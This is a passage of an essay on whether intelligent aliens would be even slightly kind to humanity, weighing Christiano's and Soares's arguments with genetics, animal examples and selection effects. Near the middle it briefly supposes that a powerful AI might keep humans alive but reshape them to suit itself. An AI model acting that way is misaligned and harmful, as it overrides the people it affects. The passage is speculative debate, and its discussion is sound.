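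Such small shares could matter a great deal to us. Earth receives only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. If aliens captured all the Sun's output but gave us a millionth of it, we would have about 2,000 times as much energy as Earth now gets from sunlight. If they gave us a trillionth, we would have less than a four-hundredth of what we get now, and the oceans would freeze.

Christiano argues that natural selection hardly acts against so little kindness, and population genetics supports this claim. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a trait that reduces an individual's expected offspring by a fraction much smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. With 10,000 breeders, that threshold is 1 in 20,000, and a reduction of 1 in a million would be 50 times below it. This explains how slight kindness could persist, but not why it would appear,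 and it could also disappear by chance.

Christiano expects kindness to appear because minds are messy. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one involves some care for the weak. The argument depends on how rare such preferences are. If a mind had 100 independent preferences, each with a 1% chance of being kind, 63% of such minds would have at least one kind preference. If the chance were one in a million, only about 1 mind in 10,000 would.

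Christiano argues that intelligent aliens might be kind because the one intelligent species we have observed is at least slightly kind. A sceptic might reply that any species that looks at itself will find quirks, and that our liking ice cream is no reason to expect aliens to like it. Christiano answers that any species that expected to meet something more powerful would want to know whether it would be spared, so we aren't asking about kindness because we happen to be kind. Soares paraphrased the conclusion as a starting probability of roughly 50%, which evidence of human peculiarities might lower to 10% but not to 0.1%.

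Other animals add little to this sample. Several species comfort their companions, but there are few good examples of animals showing concern for another species. Most animals may have little idea what another species wants, though, so their indifference is weak evidence about aliens intelligent enough to find out.

Christiano also argues that Yudkowsky's list of accidents counts against the contingency argument. Humans might be a rare exception if kindness had a single strange cause, but Yudkowsky's explanation involves about ten, and nobody has shown that humans have an unusually favourable set. If each adds a little, a species that lacks some will probably have others, so humans are unlikely to be far from average.

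Whether this is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose each of ten possible causes is independently present in 20% of intelligent species.

| Causes needed for kindness | Share of species that are kind |
|---|---|
| Any one | 89% |
| At least three | 32% |
| At least five | 3% |
| All ten | 0.00001% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that people could agree on the entire list of causes and still disagree completely about aliens.

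The animal evidence suggests that kindness towards companions does not require all of the proposed causes, but that having some of them is not always enough. Prairie voles seem to care about their cagemates without religion or moral argument, while ants and meadow voles have some of the causes but show no clear concern. The causes are probably not independent. In mammals, parental care, attachment and the hormones that support them tend to occur together, so a planet without one might lack them all. There is too little evidence to say how many causes are needed for kindness towards other species.

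Christiano rejects the idea that kindness is only a misdirected response to kin. Humans can tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet they still care a little about weak strangers. He is more impressed by the argument that evolution shaped humans while we were not very intelligent and has had little time to change us since. A species that kept evolving long after it became intelligent might lose its kindness, but Christiano expects this only if kindness is a real disadvantage.

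### What kind of caring?

Soares replies that there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and that most of them wouldn't help us. Aliens might grant our wishes exactly as stated, which would benefit only people who wished very carefully. If they tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it isn't clear whether they would let it grow up. They might also give us what we want now, even if we would regret it once we were wiser.

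Soares doubts that even humans have the simple preference Christiano describes. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just fulfilling its desires. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An agent could therefore spend everything it sets aside for weaker beings on something it prefers to what they asked for.

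Marie, the wild bonobo that adopted Flora from another group, may be an example of caring that ignores what others want. If Marie took Flora from her mother, Marie's attraction to infants led her to look after Flora by wronging Flora's mother.

Christiano thinks Soares makes useful caring sound harder than it is. Most people would try something else if they discovered that their help horrified the recipient, and they don't need a theory of a creature's ideal future to see that it doesn't want to die. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly describes niceness as giving the preferences of others some intrinsic weight, and connects it with respect for boundaries. A nice person who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to making paperclips would probably leave most of their factories alone. Leaving others alone requires little sacrifice and much less understanding than improving their lives.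 But Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would come to share this ethic.

Some animals respond to what others want, as chimpanzees do when they pass a companion a tool it has asked for. Helpers that understand and respond to such signals can correct their mistakes. Aliens might not understand our signals at first, but a species that could build spaceships could presumably learn.

The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a powerful AI might keep existing humans and alter them to suit itself, instead of killing them. That would still be a bad outcome for us, and his point is that caring can take such forms.

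### Which aliens would we meet?

Even aliens that were kind to one another might be dangerous to us. In *Predicting the Future* (2022), the biologist R. D. Alexander suggests that humans use affection and loyalty within their groups to defeat other groups, and calls this combination unique to our species. But chimpanzees and banded mongooses also cooperate within their groups and have deadly fights with neighbours, so social aliens might well do the same, though bonobos are a reason to think they might not.

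Any aliens we met would also have survived long enough to travel between stars or send signals we could detect, so they would not be a random sample. *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* quotes Kershenbaum as saying it is "exceptionally likely" that any aliens we encounter will be more advanced than us. He told Carroll that he isn't worried about them, because a civilisation with enough energy to cross interstellar space could make whatever it wanted and would have no reason to plunder Earth. He also said that aliens that had survived their own wars, racism and climate change would be "probably pretty nice guys".

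These are reasons for some optimism, but neither shows that aliens would be kind. Aliens with no motive to rob us might still not care if they harmed us by accident. Surviving their own wars would require restraint towards their own species, and they might have achieved that restraint through strict central control, or because one group had eliminated its rivals. Selection could also work against kindness, since a species that wants to expand is more likely to reach us than one content to stay at home.

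The two effects could easily cancel out. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 intelligent species would be kind to outsiders, and 40% of the kind species survive to travel between stars, compared with 20% of the others. Then 40 of the 220 surviving species are kind, or 18%. If the unkind survivors are also three times as likely to come here, only 7% of our visitors will be kind, less than the original 10%.

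Repeated dealings probably wouldn't help us much either, because reciprocity tends to fail when one side is far stronger. Unless we had something the visitors wanted, we would depend on their concern for creatures that can't repay them.

The visitors might also be machines that had outlived the species that built them, though Kershenbaum finds this idea slightly unconvincing. In that case, their evolutionary history would give us less reason to expect kindness. Evolutionary history is why Yudkowsky and Soares give aliens better odds of being kind than AI.

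If we detect a signal instead of receiving a visit, the senders may be unusual in a different way. IFLScience's *The Eschatian Hypothesis* describes astronomer David Kipping's suggestion that the first signals we detect may come from dying civilisations. A species facing destruction might call out because it had nothing left to lose. Some of these civilisations may have destroyed themselves because their members couldn't get along, but others may have been unlucky. A plea for help would be weak evidence of kindness, since a selfish species would also want to be rescued.
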